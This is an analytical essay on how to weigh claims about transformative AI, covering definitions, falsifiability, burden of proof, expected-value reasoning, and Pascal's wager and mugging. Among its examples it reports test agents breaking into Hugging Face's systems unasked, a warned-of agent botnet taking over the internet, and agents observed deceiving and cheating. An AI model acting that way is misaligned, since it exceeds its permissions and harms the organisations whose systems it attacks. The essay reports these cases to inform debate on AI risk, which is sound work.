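# Why claims about transformative AI are hard to criticise, and how to evaluate them

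## What the claims are and what makes a claim hard to criticise

Claims about transformative AI are predictions that artificial intelligence will change human society as deeply as farming and industry did, or will destroy it, often within a few years. Some of the people who make these predictions run companies that build AI, and others want nobody to build it. Arguments over the predictions often come down to a sceptic asking for evidence and a proponent answering, "But what if it's true?"

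Hardly anyone wants to say that the end of society would not matter, and a sceptic who asks for evidence again after that reply sounds indifferent to it. Yet the proponent has given no reason to believe the prediction. People can defend true and false claims equally easily in this way, so the sceptic's difficulty is not evidence for either side.

### The terms

The usual meaning of "transformative AI" comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Because that definition leaves a lot to judgement, he added three more concrete descriptions, any one of which would be enough. The first is AI that can do all the work of human scientists in developing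 a technology that then drives such a transition. The second is AI that can do, at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages in 2016. The third is AI at the centre of a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The size of the change is easy to underestimate. Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019) that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it, partly because "4th industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars.

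Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Karnofsky quoted a stricter definition, which requires the machine to perform any intellectual task that a human being can. A system might meet the looser definition years before the stricter one. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person at nearly every intellectual task. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This might include a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, but not a terrible war from which society recovered.

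AGI and superintelligence are defined by what a system can do, while transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world. Karnofsky chose the broader term to include AI that speeds up a few important sciences but is poor at much else. A sceptic who shows that AGI is distant therefore still has to show that transformative AI is distant too. Likewise, a proponent who shows that AI will upend the economy has not shown that superintelligence is near.

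### Who makes the claims

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made both a hopeful claim and an alarming one in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and create a world of abundance. He also wrote that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

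Amodei gave two reasons for alarm. The first is that AI now helps to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he thinks progress has become drastically faster since about the summer. The second is that in July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He proposes "pacing", in which companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe and let outside evaluators confirm that they are safe. He wants evaluators working inside each company first, then coordination among companies in democracies, then coordination between governments worldwide.

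His main rivals quickly agreed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier", and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also names Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as supporters. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) then proposed principles for legislation, including speed limits on recursive self-improvement. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, and held that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

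Laboratory staff had spoken up before him. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of capabilities growing beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace that work. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Some went much further in their personal comments. Shengjia Zhao of Meta wrote that the leading laboratories are "very close" to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every metric of intelligence. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

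The starkest version comes from outside the companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, argued in a 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviewed the book and judged its thesis unproven. The AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatures on an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, in favour of a moratorium on superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz, an independent commentator who writes as thezvi, finds Amodei too hopeful, and complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts more than he argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. So some people who don't think AI is overrated also complain that claims about it lack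 enough support.

### Four questions in one

The exchange at the start mixes four questions: whether the predicted event is possible, how likely it is, how good or bad it would be, and what anyone should do about it. The sceptic asked how likely the event was, but the proponent replied with how bad it would be and hinted at what to do.

Amodei's warning about the botnet shows how one sentence can touch all four and settle few of them:

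- On possibility, he writes that a swarm "could be capable" of taking over the internet, and puts a date on it: between March and September 2027.
- On likelihood, he calls it "my worry" and gives no probability.
- On how bad it would be, he names a sum, potentially hundreds of billions of dollars, and expects the scale of damage to grow if AI becomes more powerful without guardrails.
- On what to do, he proposes pacing.

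Someone can accept the warning as written whether they put the chance of such a botnet at one in a hundred or one in two. The July incident is good evidence that present agents will sometimes attack targets nobody gave them, but it is only indirect evidence about how soon a swarm could seize and hold the whole internet. That depends on how fast capabilities grow and how well defenders respond.

Karnofsky's 2016 essay shows that a proponent can keep the questions separate. He first argued that a transition on this scale is possible, since two have happened in the last 10,000 years or so. He then treated timing as a separate, "thornier" matter and put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, an estimate he called moderately robust. He was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. He left the risks, and what to do about them,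 for later. A reader can reject the 10% estimate and still accept that such a transition is possible, because he supports the two claims separately.

People often misreport each other's views on what to do about AI. In CNN's story on the staff statement, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold (2026) wrote that the signatories urged the government to slow AI down. They had asked for tools that would make slowing down possible, which someone could want even if they thought disaster fairly unlikely. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz credited the statement's wide support partly to this restraint, because people could sign it without endorsing a particular view of the risk. Laura Weidinger of Google added a comment that begins, "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity", and concludes that people should introduce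 it deliberately. Her claim is conditional, so it leaves open how likely AI is to be that transformational.

In November, Amodei rejected the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. If he is right, "how likely is disaster?" has no single answer unless the speaker specifies what people will do in the meantime. The chance of catastrophe if nobody takes precautions may be much higher than the chance given the precautions people will probably take, so two forecasters who seem to disagree may be answering different versions of the question.

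### What would count against a claim

A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation. "The bridge will close on Monday" is falsifiable because traffic on the bridge all Monday would refute it, whereas no amount of traffic would refute "The bridge may close some day."

A claim about what AI could do is harder to refute than a claim about what it will do. Amodei's hope is that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years". If the cures have not come by 2036, he can reply that the world failed to take the opportunity, a defence he would not have if he had written "will cure". Amodei has endorsed a stricter standard for alarming claims. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes him as requiring that the search for evidence "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger".

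Claims stated as probabilities need a less strict test. If 2036 passes without transformative AI, that will not show Karnofsky's "at least 10%" was wrong, since he allowed up to a 90% chance of that outcome. Critics can still test such a forecast by checking whether events the forecaster gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, or by asking which earlier developments should raise or lower the figure. They can reasonably demand that some observation would make the forecaster less confident, even if no single observation would refute the claim.

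### Three reasons why criticism fails

One reason is that the claim concerns the future, so the deciding evidence does not exist yet, which is not a fault in the claim. *Superintelligence*, a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski published on his website Idle Words, gives a good example. In 1945 the physicists preparing the first atomic test had to ask whether it could set the atmosphere on fire. Nobody could safely run the experiment, but they understood the laws governing nuclear reactions fairly well, and their analysis showed a satisfactory margin of safety. Forecasts about AI have no comparably settled theory behind them, which is a reason for wide uncertainty on all sides, sceptics included. Karnofsky quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng as placing the danger perhaps hundreds of years away, perhaps thousands, and adds that he could find no systematic arguments for such a view.

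Vagueness, by contrast, is a fault, because nobody can tell what would fulfil or refute a vague prediction. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists four existing definitions of transformative AI and describes them all as "somewhat ambiguous". The staff statement is also vague where it makes forecasts. A "real risk" might mean 2% or 60%, and a reporter for Fortune (2026) called the language "notably careful and slightly vague". Including a number would have lost the statement signatories, but without one, later events can hardly show the forecast to have been mistaken. It is just as hard to show that a sceptic is mistaken if they call AI "overhyped" and never name anything that it will fail to do.

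The remaining fault lies in how people defend a claim. An immunising strategy is a feature of a belief, or a way of defending it, that protects it from contrary evidence. The reply "But what if it's true?" becomes an immunising strategy when the proponent would give it whatever the sceptic had found.

Such a strategy can be hard to distinguish from an honest but inconvenient hypothesis. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an AI which people can safely test operates "under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. If so, we can learn little about the dangerous case from good results on today's safety tests. That might be correct; a spacecraft can pass every test on Earth and fail near Mars. But as Kraus points out, they do not make clear why they expect such a clean break between the two regimes. Their expectation is a claim about how machine abilities grow, and evidence can bear on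 it, such as whether abilities jump or climb steadily, and whether safety methods that work on one generation of models keep working on the next. If proponents let such evidence change their minds, their claim is hard to test but not immune to criticism, as it would be if they explained away every result.

Sceptics can also argue in ways that are hard to criticise. Cegłowski imagines visitors in robes who make an irrefutable case that a UFO is coming, and advises the householder to judge them by their robes rather than their argument. This advice gives some protection against clever strangers, but a sceptic who relied on it alone could never learn that a strange claim was true, because they would treat a better argument only as evidence that the visitors were more persuasive. Cegłowski also offers eleven arguments against the substance of the case for dangerous superintelligence.

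### How the complaint developed

Cegłowski gave his talk, subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People", at a web conference in Zagreb in October 2016. He was criticising *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and he called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but impossible to test with the technology of the day. People still share the talk, as Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) shows. In 2025 and 2026 new critics made related complaints. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport writes of a "philosopher's fallacy". Others include Mechanize, an AI start-up; the AI Now Institute; the journalist Will Douglas Heaven; the writer Eryk Salvaggio; and Dave Karpf, whose *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) replies to Amodei's September essay. By then the dispute had moved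 from a philosopher's book to the plans of companies with products on sale. Cegłowski's remark about experiment was also out of date. Amodei compares safety research on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Researchers can now watch AI agents deceive, cheat and break into computers, though they still have no superintelligence to observe.

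## Answering doubt with "but what if it's true?"

Suppose a sceptic gives reasons why superintelligence probably won't arrive within ten years, and a proponent answers, "But what if it's true?" The proponent leaves those reasons unanswered and changes the subject from how likely superintelligence is to how much it would matter, on which the two probably agree. If the sceptic goes back to how likely it is, the proponent can ask the question again, because only a proof of impossibility would answer it. Nobody has such a proof about AI, or about most other things that might happen in the next ten years. Once the sceptic admits to having no proof, the proponent can treat that as agreement that somebody must act.

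Asking "but what if it's true?" shifts the burden of proof. The proponent first claimed that superintelligence is coming, which needs evidence, but now defends only the claim that it might come, which needs almost none. The sceptic, who had only expressed an ordinary doubt, now has to prove that it won't come. The same reply protects hopeful claims, as when someone who doubts that AI will cure cancer is asked, "But what if it does?"

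A comment under Newport's essay shows how easily a careful person can argue like this. The commenter, a computer engineer who works in cyber security and is wary of the enthusiasm for AI, thought it made no difference "how it's built, or even if it can't be built". The engineer was concerned with where people would be if someone did turn out to be able to build it, and wrote that it was better to think about that now and even try to get treaties in place. The engineer used the same question to support both, although thinking takes little effort and a treaty that stopped companies from developing a technology could mean giving up a great deal.

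### When the stakes are a reason to act

The question can be reasonable. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that the evidence needed to accept a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. A manufacturer should want far stronger evidence that a medicine contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis, or rejecting a true one, inductive risk.

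Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, since they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Heather Douglas has since argued that the consequences of error matter earlier too, for instance when researchers must decide whether an ambiguous tissue sample shows a tumour. These philosophers disagree about how much values should influence science, but none of them claims that a hypothesis becomes more probable because it would be terrible if true.

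If people keep the probability separate from the decision, as Jeffrey wanted, they can use a simple rule. Let p be the probability of the harm if nobody takes the measure under discussion, and e the share of that risk that the measure would remove. Let L be the loss if the harm occurs, and C the cost of the measure, including any benefits that people give up by taking it. The measure is worth its cost if

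p × e × L > C

The left-hand side is the loss that the measure prevents on average. Set L at 1,000 units, and compare a measure that costs 1 unit with one that costs 200:

| Cost of the measure | p × e must exceed | p must exceed, if the measure removes half the risk | p must exceed, if it removes a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 200 | 0.2 | 40% | no probability is high enough |

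Someone who puts the risk at 2% should pay for the cheap measure and refuse the expensive one, whether each removes half of the risk or a tenth. An expensive measure that removed only a tenth of the risk would be a mistake even if disaster were certain, because it would cost 200 units and save 100.

"What if it's true?" can therefore be a good reason to fund research but a poor reason to shut down an industry, even with the same estimate of p. The question draws attention to L but provides no information about p or about whether the proposed measure would work, so it shouldn't make anyone more convinced that disaster is coming. Research can also improve the estimates of p and e before anyone commits to a costly measure, an advantage the formula leaves out.

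A measure can pass this rule and still be a worse use of the money than another. And if people can set L as high as they like, almost any p will justify almost any cost, which is the problem behind Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging.

The philosopher Richard Chappell reasons along these lines in *X-risk agnosticism*. He trusts that any given nuclear reactor has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing catastrophically in his lifetime, but he still wants it to have safety engineers. He leans towards a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe of any kind this century, though he admits that he basically made the number up. He reaches it by dividing his confidence among several ways of estimating the risk, some of them pessimistic. If someone puts nine-tenths of their confidence in a method that gives a risk near zero, and a tenth in a method that gives 10%, their combined estimate is about 1%.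 Chappell concludes that spending 0.001% of the world's resources on such risks would be too little and 99.9% far too much. Nearly every real proposal lies between those two figures, so his conclusion leaves most of the policy argument unsettled.

His average is only as reliable as the weights he gives the methods. People can always invent another method that produces a gloomy result, and if each one received a little weight just because someone had proposed it, the estimate would rise as people invented more of them.

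### Possibilities that point the other way

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson met this problem in debates about nanotechnology. Critics warned that self-replicating machines might replace the human race, and enthusiasts promised tiny devices that would clear blocked arteries, but nobody knew whether either could be built. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, Hansson (2005) defined a mere-possibility argument as one that draws a conclusion from the mere possibility that an action will have certain consequences. The conclusion can be negative, that we should not take the action because it could lead to something bad, or positive, that we should take it because it could lead to something good.

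People can often repair such an argument by adding a probability. Hansson imagines a smoker who hears that cigarettes can kill and retorts that the newspapers say the same of eggs, meat and milk. The retort fails once the other speaker answers that about half of smokers die early because of smoking.

Hansson thinks some mere-possibility arguments are sound without any such repair. In one example, a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol, holds it to their own head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when somebody warns that it could be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but the visitor should still put it down. In terms of the formula, even a tiny p is enough, because putting the pistol down removes the whole risk and the visitor loses nothing by doing so. Hansson contrasts this with a demand to stop research on devices that deliver drugs to the right organ,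 because they might have toxic effects that nobody discovers for years. Stopping that research could deprive patients of a better treatment, so the bare possibility of harm is much less persuasive.

But people can produce these arguments without end. For example, almost any action could set off social conflicts that end in a war. Hansson worries that people will consider only the possibilities somebody has already mentioned, or only the ones that suit them, and he offers two tests as a remedy.

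The test of alternative effects is to look for an opposite result of the same action that is at least as plausible and at least as important. For example, some people argue that nobody should build advanced AI because it could destroy humanity. Amodei's hope that AI could cure most major diseases is not important enough to offset this risk, because a delay in finding cures, however painful, is a smaller loss than extinction. The possibility that AI will save humanity from another source of extinction, such as an engineered pandemic, is a better match. The proponent then has to say which of the two outcomes is more likely, which was the sceptic's original question.

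To apply the test of alternative causes, we ask whether the result would be just as possible without the action. Hansson sets aside the criticism that nanotechnology would divide those who had it from those who did not, because people could say this of any useful technology. He applies the same test to the hope that nanotechnology will make desalination cheap. Nobody knows which technology will do that, if any does, so the hope is no reason to favour nanotechnology over biotechnology until someone outlines a credible method. The same objection applies to a bare promise that AI will cure a particular disease.

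The fear of losing control to a superintelligent machine passes this test when the question is whether anyone should build one, because without the machine there would be nothing to lose control to. It may fail when the question is whether a single company should stop, because if its rivals would build the machine anyway, stopping would reduce the danger only slightly.

*Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (Hansson, 2011) makes the two tests one stage of a five-step procedure. People first collect possibilities that point in different directions, and scientists then try to make them more specific or refute them. After the tests, people judge how serious the surviving arguments are, based on whether the effect would be new, unlimited in space and time, or disruptive to complex systems. Finally, they look for a course of action they could defend in hindsight. Superintelligence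 would be new and its effects could reach everywhere, so the procedure does not justify ignoring it, but the proponent still has to submit the claim to the scientists.

### From "if" to "when"

In 2007 Alfred Nordmann, another philosopher who wrote about nanotechnology, criticised an "if and then" pattern in some of the speculation. A sentence begins with a technology that might become possible and ends with a consequence that demands attention now, so the supposition comes to look inevitable. Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics* gives the example that if molecular nanotechnology is possible, then we need to prepare for global abundance and adjust our economies. Nordmann wanted people to examine the present conditions that determine whether the "if" can come true. He also argued that "ethical concern is a scarce resource" and that people should not waste it on incredible futures.

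Rebecca Roache replied that if an outcome would be bad enough, a cost-benefit analysis favours preparing for it even if it is highly unlikely. She is right that low probability alone is no reason to ignore something, as the formula shows. But her reply doesn't address Nordmann's point about grammar. He was objecting to people who drop the low probability partway through a sentence, whereas a cost-benefit analysis has to include it throughout.

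In *The Case Against Superintelligence*, a 2025 podcast episode, Newport made a similar charge against people who warn about AI. He does not object to thought experiments and calls Bostrom's book good philosophy. People commit what he calls the philosopher's fallacy when they work out the consequences of an assumption in such alarming detail that they forget it was an assumption. He imagines a bioethicist who reads *Jurassic Park*, spends 20 years studying how high fences should be to hold velociraptors, and then declares that society is unprepared for dinosaurs, though nobody knows how to clone one. In his essay, Newport dates the mistake to the release of ChatGPT. He thinks many people then stopped asking what would happen *if* superintelligence came and began asking what would happen *when* it did.

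Some people may well have made that slip, but Newport gives little evidence of who did. The charge doesn't fit Karnofsky, who published a probability for transformative AI in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. It fits Yudkowsky poorly too, since he told Ezra Klein that he had been very worried since 2003. ChatGPT was also evidence, because a person who saw a machine do things they had thought were decades away had some reason to raise their estimate. Moving from "if" towards "when" is a fallacy only if the change is larger than the evidence justifies.

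A safety researcher called Steven, who himself doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence, gives a detailed reply in the comments on Newport's essay. He asks whether Newport thinks superintelligence is impossible, almost certainly more than 20 years away, or something that might or might not happen within 20 years. If the last, Steven says, people should plan for it, as they plan 20 years ahead for pensions and infrastructure. He then changes the dinosaur story. If tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and even the sceptics among them expected it in about 15 years, he argues, a talk on fences would be perfectly sensible.

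Steven goes beyond asking "what if?" by giving a probability, about 50% within 20 years, and saying that anything from 20% to 80% is reasonable. Another reader doubted this, writing that people expected self-driving cars to take over by the 2020s and that fusion reactors are always 15 years away. The reader added that the brain being a physical object doesn't mean anyone will soon copy what it does, since mind-reading should be possible for the same reason and doesn't seem close. Both are arguing about likelihood, which the "what if" reply had left out.

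Newport argued that the probability was low because progress had stalled. He said that larger language models no longer brought large gains, and that fewer people were using AI to write whole programs. Dotterrer, in *In Defense of Superintelligence*, accepted much of this description of the industry but objected to the inference. A slowdown in one method affects when superintelligence might arrive, but it doesn't show that nobody can build it. Anyone repeating Newport's conclusion now also needs newer evidence. In 2025 he said most computer scientists thought it nonsense that AI would build ever better AI, but by September 2026 Amodei was reporting that AI helps to build its successors. Amodei sells AI, so his report isn't conclusive.

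### An argument from 1%

In January 2026 Chappell published a deliberately minimal argument for worrying about AI safety, and asked those who disagreed to say which premise they rejected. In outline it runs:

1. Humanity will develop superintelligence sooner or later.
2. Nobody can be confident that this is more than a decade away, and a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it happens within five years.
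3. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it.
4. People should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or of losing control over their future, and a 1% chance of such a technology within a decade counts as one.

He concludes that the risk from AI warrants urgent investigation and precautions. He is answering people who think the subject isn't worth discussing, and he does not specify what the precautions should be.

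The first premise is stronger than necessary. A reader who thinks superintelligence may never come can give it a 1% chance of arriving in the next five years, and the rest of the argument still works.

Most of the dispute in the comments was over the second. An AI researcher argued that the chance of superintelligence arriving in any particular decade is far below 1%. In this researcher's view, recent progress doesn't raise the figure, because language models cannot work out what they are bad at and then learn it efficiently. Chappell answered that superintelligence is more likely in a decade with startling progress and worried experts than in other decades. The researcher pointed to the 1840s, when Ada Lovelace and Luigi Menabrea wrote about Charles Babbage's design for a computer. They too saw rapid progress, but the first general-purpose electronic computer took another hundred years.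 Chappell replied that Lovelace could have been 99% sure that some obstacle would cause such a delay and still have allowed a 1% chance of rapid success.

Chappell has the stronger argument here, but only because he claims so little. The researcher gives good reasons to doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. Those reasons aren't enough to reject the premise, which would require being more than 99% sure that no method will get there in five years. Still, not everyone has to accept a chance of at least 1%. Another commenter, who mostly agreed with Chappell, started from a 25% chance over the next century, divided it evenly among the decades and then cut the result to a fifth out of caution. The commenter thought the resulting 0.5% chance for the next decade was still worth worrying about.

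The third premise, "Nobody can be confident that humanity would survive", doesn't specify a probability. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could accept it, and so could someone who puts it at 95%. If superintelligence has a 1% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of killing everyone if it does, the risk is 0.1%. A precaution that removes a tenth of that risk is worth taking if it costs less than a ten-thousandth of the loss. When the loss is everyone's life, that still justifies a large budget. But one commenter put the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at one in ten million, and knew of no quantitative model that suggested otherwise. At that figure, the budget would be 10,000 times smaller. The commenter supported some investigation and some precautions but denied that more were urgent.

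The fourth premise groups measures that require little with ones that could require a lot, as the engineer did with thinking and treaties. It also leaves out whether the measures would work. The AI researcher argued that safety research already has plenty of money and that nobody can study a technology that doesn't exist. "What if it's true?" doesn't answer this objection, which is about whether the measures would work (e) and would stand even if superintelligence were certain. The researcher overstates the objection, since people can already study misbehaving AI agents, though it's uncertain how much they can learn from those about a superintelligent one.

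Chappell's argument succeeds against people who refuse to discuss the subject, and it supports funding research. It doesn't support halting AI development unless someone adds figures for the losses a halt would cause and the risk it would remove, and he doesn't claim otherwise.

### Who has to prove what

The AI researcher also told Chappell's defenders that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that whoever makes a claim bears the burden of proof. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky (2021) accepted the first point but denied that transformative AI within a few decades is as extraordinary a claim as people think. He estimated the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

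Karnofsky thinks that people who call a forecast "too wild" usually have in mind a simple way of looking at it that makes it seem very unlikely. For example, most start-ups don't become the next Google, so a founder who predicts that theirs will needs strong evidence. This way of looking at a forecast gives a starting probability, or prior, and the burden of proof is the evidence needed to move from the prior to the forecast. He then works through several possible priors for AI.

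One estimate of the chance of AGI comes from a report that left out almost everything about how AI works and considered only how long people had been trying to build it, how much effort they had put in, and their lack of success so far. The report extends the mathematics of an old puzzle about how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it always has. In the simplest version, if something has failed to happen N times in a row, the chance that it happens next time is 1/(N + 2). After ten failures that is 1 in 12, and after a thousand it is about 1 in 1,000. People have been trying to build AI only since about 1956, so their failure so far is weaker evidence against success soon than thousands of years of failure would be. The report's best guesses for AGI were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

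Karnofsky called these figures "not much lower" than his own. That is true for 2036 but understates the gap for the later dates. The strength of evidence can be measured by its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Moving from 8% to 10% for 2036 takes evidence with a ratio of only about 1.3. For the later dates, moving from 13% to 50% takes a ratio of about 7, and moving from 20% to two-thirds takes 8. Evidence that strong is common in ordinary life, but a proponent still has to produce it. Somewhat weaker evidence may be enough, because transformative AI could arrive without AGI.

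Karnofsky also makes a grander claim, that there is a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history, and this claim needs much stronger evidence. Counting centuries gives a prior between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, or lower if civilisation lasts for billions of years. He argues that our century is clearly unusual, since the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier ones together, and he settles on a prior of about 1 in 1,000. Starting from that prior, a forecaster needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of roughly 180 to reach 15%, and more than 400 to reach 30%. Evidence that would be ample for transformative AI could therefore fall far short for the grander claim, so readers should check which claim an argument supports. *The wild and wacky claims of Karnofsky's Most Important Century* argues that his claims are vague and seem to shift,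 and that he promises more rigour than he delivers.

Karnofsky has more trouble with the objection about economic growth. The economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, and transformative AI might mean growth of 100% a year or more. He says this makes him especially sceptical of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036. He answers that growth sped up over the longer run of history, and cites a projection of that acceleration which implies explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, though he warns against relying on it. He answers the complaint that people have always hyped AI by citing a review that places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973 and finds that few experts afterwards expected human-level machines soon. He discloses that Open Philanthropy, which he helped to lead, produced the reports behind all these answers except the one about centuries.

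His last reply is to people who distrust anyone who says their own cause is hugely important. He agrees that most such people must be wrong, but says that somebody may really live in the most important century, and that it is dangerous to follow a rule that would always lead them to deny it. This is partly a "what if it's true?" argument. The rule would be right in nearly every century, and he objects to it because of how much would be lost in the exception. That is a fair reason to look into a strange claim, but it gives no reason to think the claim is true.

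### "Nobody knows, so it will be fine"

Sceptics can also treat uncertainty as evidence. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post Scott Alexander wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten when the language model GPT-4 was new, describes the error of arguing that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine.

Alexander was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of fire, the printing press or fossil fuels, and that nobody can foresee those of AI. Cowen called existential risk from AI a distant possibility, "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine", and concluded that we should go ahead with AI. Alexander, who put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33%, tried three ways of making sense of this argument.

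Perhaps Cowen meant that inventions hardly ever kill everyone, so people need strong evidence before they expect this one to. Alexander replies that the answer depends on which cases one counts. None of the hundred or so major inventions since farming began has wiped out humanity. But in about a dozen cases, he says, a more intelligent human species succeeded an earlier one, and the earlier species disappeared every time. Choosing one comparison over the other requires an argument, which Cowen had not given. The record of inventions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone looking back will find that humanity survived, however great the risks were.

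Or he may have meant that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes. Alexander imagines a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders in need of uranium, or they might kill everyone. Thinking up other possibilities doesn't make it less likely that they will kill everyone.

The remaining possibility is that people should treat a danger as zero until someone proves it exists. Alexander recalls that early in the coronavirus pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between people, before anyone had studied whether it could. *Fallacies of risk* (Hansson, 2004) lists a "proof-seeking fallacy" among ten errors common in public debates about risk, and the name fits this error well.

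Alexander makes a mistake of his own at the end, when he says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" cannot all have a probability of 50%, because no two of them can be true together, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%. Neither proponents nor sceptics can get a probability from ignorance alone, but ignorance should make confident people on both sides less confident.

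Cowen's argument is stronger as a claim about what to do. If nobody can foresee what AI will bring, nobody can be sure that a given precaution will help, so e may be close to zero, or the precaution may even do harm. That would be a reason to hesitate over drastic measures, even for someone who takes the risk seriously. But Cowen would need to show that safety work on today's AI is as hopeless as planning for the printing press would have been in 1450. His examples show only that people failed to predict the press's long-term effects, not that every precaution would have been useless.

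## Small probabilities multiplied by very large stakes

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that one project will certainly save 99 lives, and that another has a one-in-ten-billion chance of saving a trillion. The second project counts as

1/10,000,000,000 × 1,000,000,000,000 = 100 lives

Anyone who ranks actions by expected value alone should therefore choose it, although it will almost certainly save nobody. A sceptic might object that the real chance is a thousand times smaller, which would cut the figure to a tenth of a life. But if the proponent answers that the future could hold a thousand trillion people, the figure is 100 again. A large enough stake can offset any probability above zero, however small.

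Only a proof that the outcome is impossible would answer this argument, as with "what if it's true?". In the threshold formula, nobody has set a limit on L.

### Pascal's wager

The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a believer gains an eternity of happiness if God exists, and loses only some pleasures and the time spent in church if God doesn't. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so belief seems to be the better bet however unlikely it is that God exists.

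According to the many-gods objection, the same calculation supports every religion that promises eternal happiness, including those that condemn each other's followers. It even supports atheism, because there might be a "Professor God" who lets only atheists into heaven, as Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests in *Pascal's Mugging*, a 2007 blog post. Belief and disbelief then both have infinite expected value, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer either. It also gives no reason to choose the most likely god, because a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-billion chance of an infinite reward have the same expected value. People who want the evidence about God to matter have to give up the calculation that made the wager look so strong.

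### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky's post describes a version without infinity. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill far more people than there are atoms in the known universe.

The trick works because very large numbers can have short descriptions. In some formal theories of reasoning, a hypothesis's starting probability depends on the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it, and halves with each extra binary digit. With the right notation, one more symbol can make a large number vastly larger while adding very little to the program. The stranger can therefore increase the threat much faster than its probability falls.

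One reader replied that refusing to pay might just as easily save those people, so the two possibilities cancel out. This is the many-gods objection again, but it is weaker when the numbers are finite, because even a tiny difference between the two probabilities, multiplied by the vast number of lives, still decides the matter. Another reader thought the probabilities would differ, because people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Yudkowsky would not have paid, but he admitted that he had no satisfactory theory of why not. He worried that an AI that strictly multiplied probabilities by stakes would pay, because it would have no common sense to stop it.

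*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger offers to repay ten times the contents of Pascal's wallet the next day. Pascal puts the chance of repayment at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal sensibly replies that this larger promise is much harder to believe.

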